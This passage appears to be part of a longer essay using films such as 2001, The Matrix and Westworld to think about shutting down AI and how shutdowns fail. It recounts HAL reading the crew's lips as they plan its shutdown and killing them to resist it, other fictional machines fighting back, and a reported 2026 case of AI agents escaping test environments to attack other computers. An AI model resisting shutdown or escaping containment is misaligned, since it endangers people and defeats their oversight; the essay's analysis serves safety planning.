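In Stanley Kubrick's film 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968), the astronauts manage to switch off their computer. HAL 9000, which controls a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter, predicts that part of the antenna will fail. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a small pod so that HAL can't hear them discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips through the window.

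They decide to put the part back and see whether it fails. While Poole is outside doing this, HAL kills him. It then kills the three crew members in hibernation and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock without a helmet and disconnects HAL by hand, one module at a time.

Bowman succeeds because the ship's designers had left him an airlock and modules that he could operate himself. The astronauts had also planned for a safe state, agreeing in the pod that they would have to disconnect HAL's higher functions but leave on the automatic systems that run the ship. Cutting all the power could have left Bowman in the same position as the supervisors in Westworld.

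Bowman and Poole's decision to wait was reasonable. Losing the computer on the way to Jupiter would have seriously harmed the mission, and one doubtful prediction was weak evidence that HAL was dangerous. Their mistake was to leave HAL in control of the pods, the doors and the hibernation equipment while they waited. By the time Bowman reached HAL's modules, four of the five people on board were dead.

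### Darkening the sky in The Matrix

In The Matrix (1999), the rebel Morpheus explains how people lost a war against intelligent machines. People darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, but the machines survived. They now grow people in pods and use their bodies for energy, while a computer simulation occupies the people's minds. "The Second Renaissance" (2003), a two-part animated film, tells more of the story. The machines have founded their own country, and human governments attack it with nuclear weapons. The machines withstand the heat and radiation better than people would and begin to win the war. The governments then cover the Earth with black cloud.

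This plan darkens the sky, and it stays dark, but the governments had already misjudged what darkness would do to each side.

#### Other sources of power

Sunlight is by far the largest source of energy on Earth, but the machines could use uranium, coal or the heat of the Earth's interior instead. The governments knew about nuclear energy, since they had just used nuclear bombs against the machines. Morpheus mentions that the machines have a form of fusion.

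Suppose sunlight had supplied 90% of the machines' power. The remaining 10% would have kept some of them running while the others switched themselves off and waited. If the running machines could double that supply every year, they would have regained their full supply in about three years and four months. Sunlight was also still available above the cloud. In The Matrix Revolutions (2003), a ship climbs through the cloud into clear sunlight, then loses power and falls back, so solar panels up there might have been hard to maintain.

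#### Harm to people

People needed the sun more than the machines did, because nearly all human food comes from plants or from animals that eat them. The world's grain stocks usually cover only a few months of consumption, and people can't shut down for three years as a machine can. The plan could work only if the machines ran out of energy before people ran out of food. Vermeer set a similar condition for using an electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI. The governments also had no way to clear the sky if the plan failed.

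#### People as a power source

The machines' replacement for sunlight makes even less sense. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, and all of that energy comes from food. Over any long period, the machines have to put in at least as much energy as they get out:

food energy ≥ body heat ≈ 100 watts

They also can't turn all of the heat into electricity. The largest share that any engine can convert depends on the temperature of the heat source and of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C (310 kelvin) in surroundings at 10°C (283 kelvin), the limit is

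1 − 283/310 ≈ 0.087

or 8.7%. The machines would therefore put in 100 watts of food and get back at most 8.7 watts of electricity. If they burned the food in an ordinary power station instead, they would get about 35 watts and wouldn't need a simulated world.

In The Matrix, the machines would get at most 70 gigawatts from eight billion people, about the output of 70 large nuclear reactors. Feeding those people would take 800 gigawatts. Morpheus says each person produces 25,000 British thermal units of heat but doesn't say over what period. At 100 watts, a person would take about three days to give off that much.

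He also explains that the machines feed the dead to the living. A human body contains roughly 500 megajoules of food energy, enough to feed one person for about two months. In a stable population where people live for 70 years, the dead would supply about 0.2% of the food. Nothing grows under a black sky, so the rest of the energy would have to come from fusion or some other source, which the machines would do better to use directly.

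Some fans have suggested that the machines really use people's brains for computing. This would solve the energy problem, because the machines would then have a reason to spend energy keeping people alive. It would also make the governments' plan to block the sun look worse, because machines that could keep billions of people alive in the dark had plenty of power without sunlight.

### Whether stories count as evidence

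People often respond to worries about AI by mentioning *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that they treat these films as historical cases. Someone who asks whether AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* might as well ask whether it did so on another planet. People don't believe the films are true, but the films come to mind as readily as real examples would.

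Yudkowsky's main point is that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, or admit that she doesn't know, but a novelist has to choose a single course of events and fill in the details. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

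He also argued that asking whether the future will be like The Matrix skips most of the reasoning needed to justify considering that scenario. He called the film's scenario a "100-bit proposition", meaning that its starting odds are about one in 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits would bring them to about one in four, and ten more would make the scenario almost certain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to establish that the scenario deserves attention. The figure of 100 bits is illustrative, but the point applies to any detailed plot that someone takes from a film without asking why it deserves consideration.

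In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described what he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate dangers that make good stories. Humanity might be more likely to die out suddenly than to fight off an army of robots, but few people would enjoy a film about sudden extinction. He suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to exciting ones. His argument was conditional, and he offered no measurements of the bias. He also said the evidence on how people misjudge risks in general was ambiguous.

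There is some evidence that people picture AI much as films do. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of people in Britain for *"Scary Robots"* (2019), and a quarter thought AI meant robots. The idea that AI would become more powerful than people was among the best known. Young and Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans and found that those who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Neither result proves that films change minds, because people who already distrust such machines may choose to watch films about them.

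#### Stories as a source of failure modes

A planner can use a story to find ways a shutdown could fail, even if she thinks the story is unlikely. She needs to list possible failures before she can estimate their probabilities, and most risk assessments treat a failure nobody listed as impossible. Westworld might prompt her to check whether the control room doors open without power, and 2001 might prompt her to check whether an AI agent can read the messages in which staff discuss switching it off. She can answer both questions by inspecting the building and the agent's permissions, so her conclusions don't depend on the films.

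When they were writing the film *WarGames*, the screenwriters asked Willis Ware, a computer security expert at RAND, whether an outsider could dial into a military computer. He told them that even a secure one might have a connection for people who worked from home at weekends. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that President Reagan saw the film in June 1983 and asked his senior general whether such a break-in was possible. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. His findings, rather than the film itself, gave Reagan the reason to sign a directive on computer security in September 1984.

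Yudkowsky would still object to this, because he thought the worst effect of borrowed stories was that they stop people from using their own imagination. That fits the fault-tree experiments, in which people who saw an incomplete list overlooked much of what was missing. Planners can reduce the problem by writing their own list before turning to fiction. They could also ask writers for new stories about their own system, as the French defence ministry did in 2020 when it recruited science-fiction authors to imagine future threats.

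#### What stories leave out

In seven of these nine stories, the machine fights back against the people trying to stop it. The exceptions are Westworld, where the robots have reserve power, and WarGames, where the danger comes from the way people wired the missiles. These nine stories are not a fair sample of fiction, but they contrast strikingly with accident investigations. No machine fought back in the accidents involving the escalator at Davis station, the breakers at Salem and the blowout preventer in the Gulf of Mexico. Instead, people failed to notice a danger, fitted or maintained a part badly, or had no instructions to act.

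Characters in these stories rarely lack the authority to shut a machine down, although missing authority is the most common gap in the recorded AI incidents. Kirk, for example, can order M-5 off as soon as he wants to. Two weeks of legal work to establish who may suspend a chatbot would be realistic but would make a dull film. Stories also leave out most successful stops, because a machine that halts when someone presses the button leaves the writer with little story to tell. Incident databases leave them out too, for a different reason, so someone who learned about shutdowns from both could easily think they almost never work.

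In 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' computers, which makes some of the fiction look less far-fetched. But the investigators found a flaw in an installation service, along with two problems that a screenwriter would probably have left out, a wrong setting and records that nobody had reviewed for months.

Crichton later said that everyone remembered the robot gunman running amok in his film Westworld, but that it also has a scene in which the staff discuss whether to close the resort. He thought the film was as much about that decision as anything else. The staff kept the resort open because they didn't really believe anything would happen.
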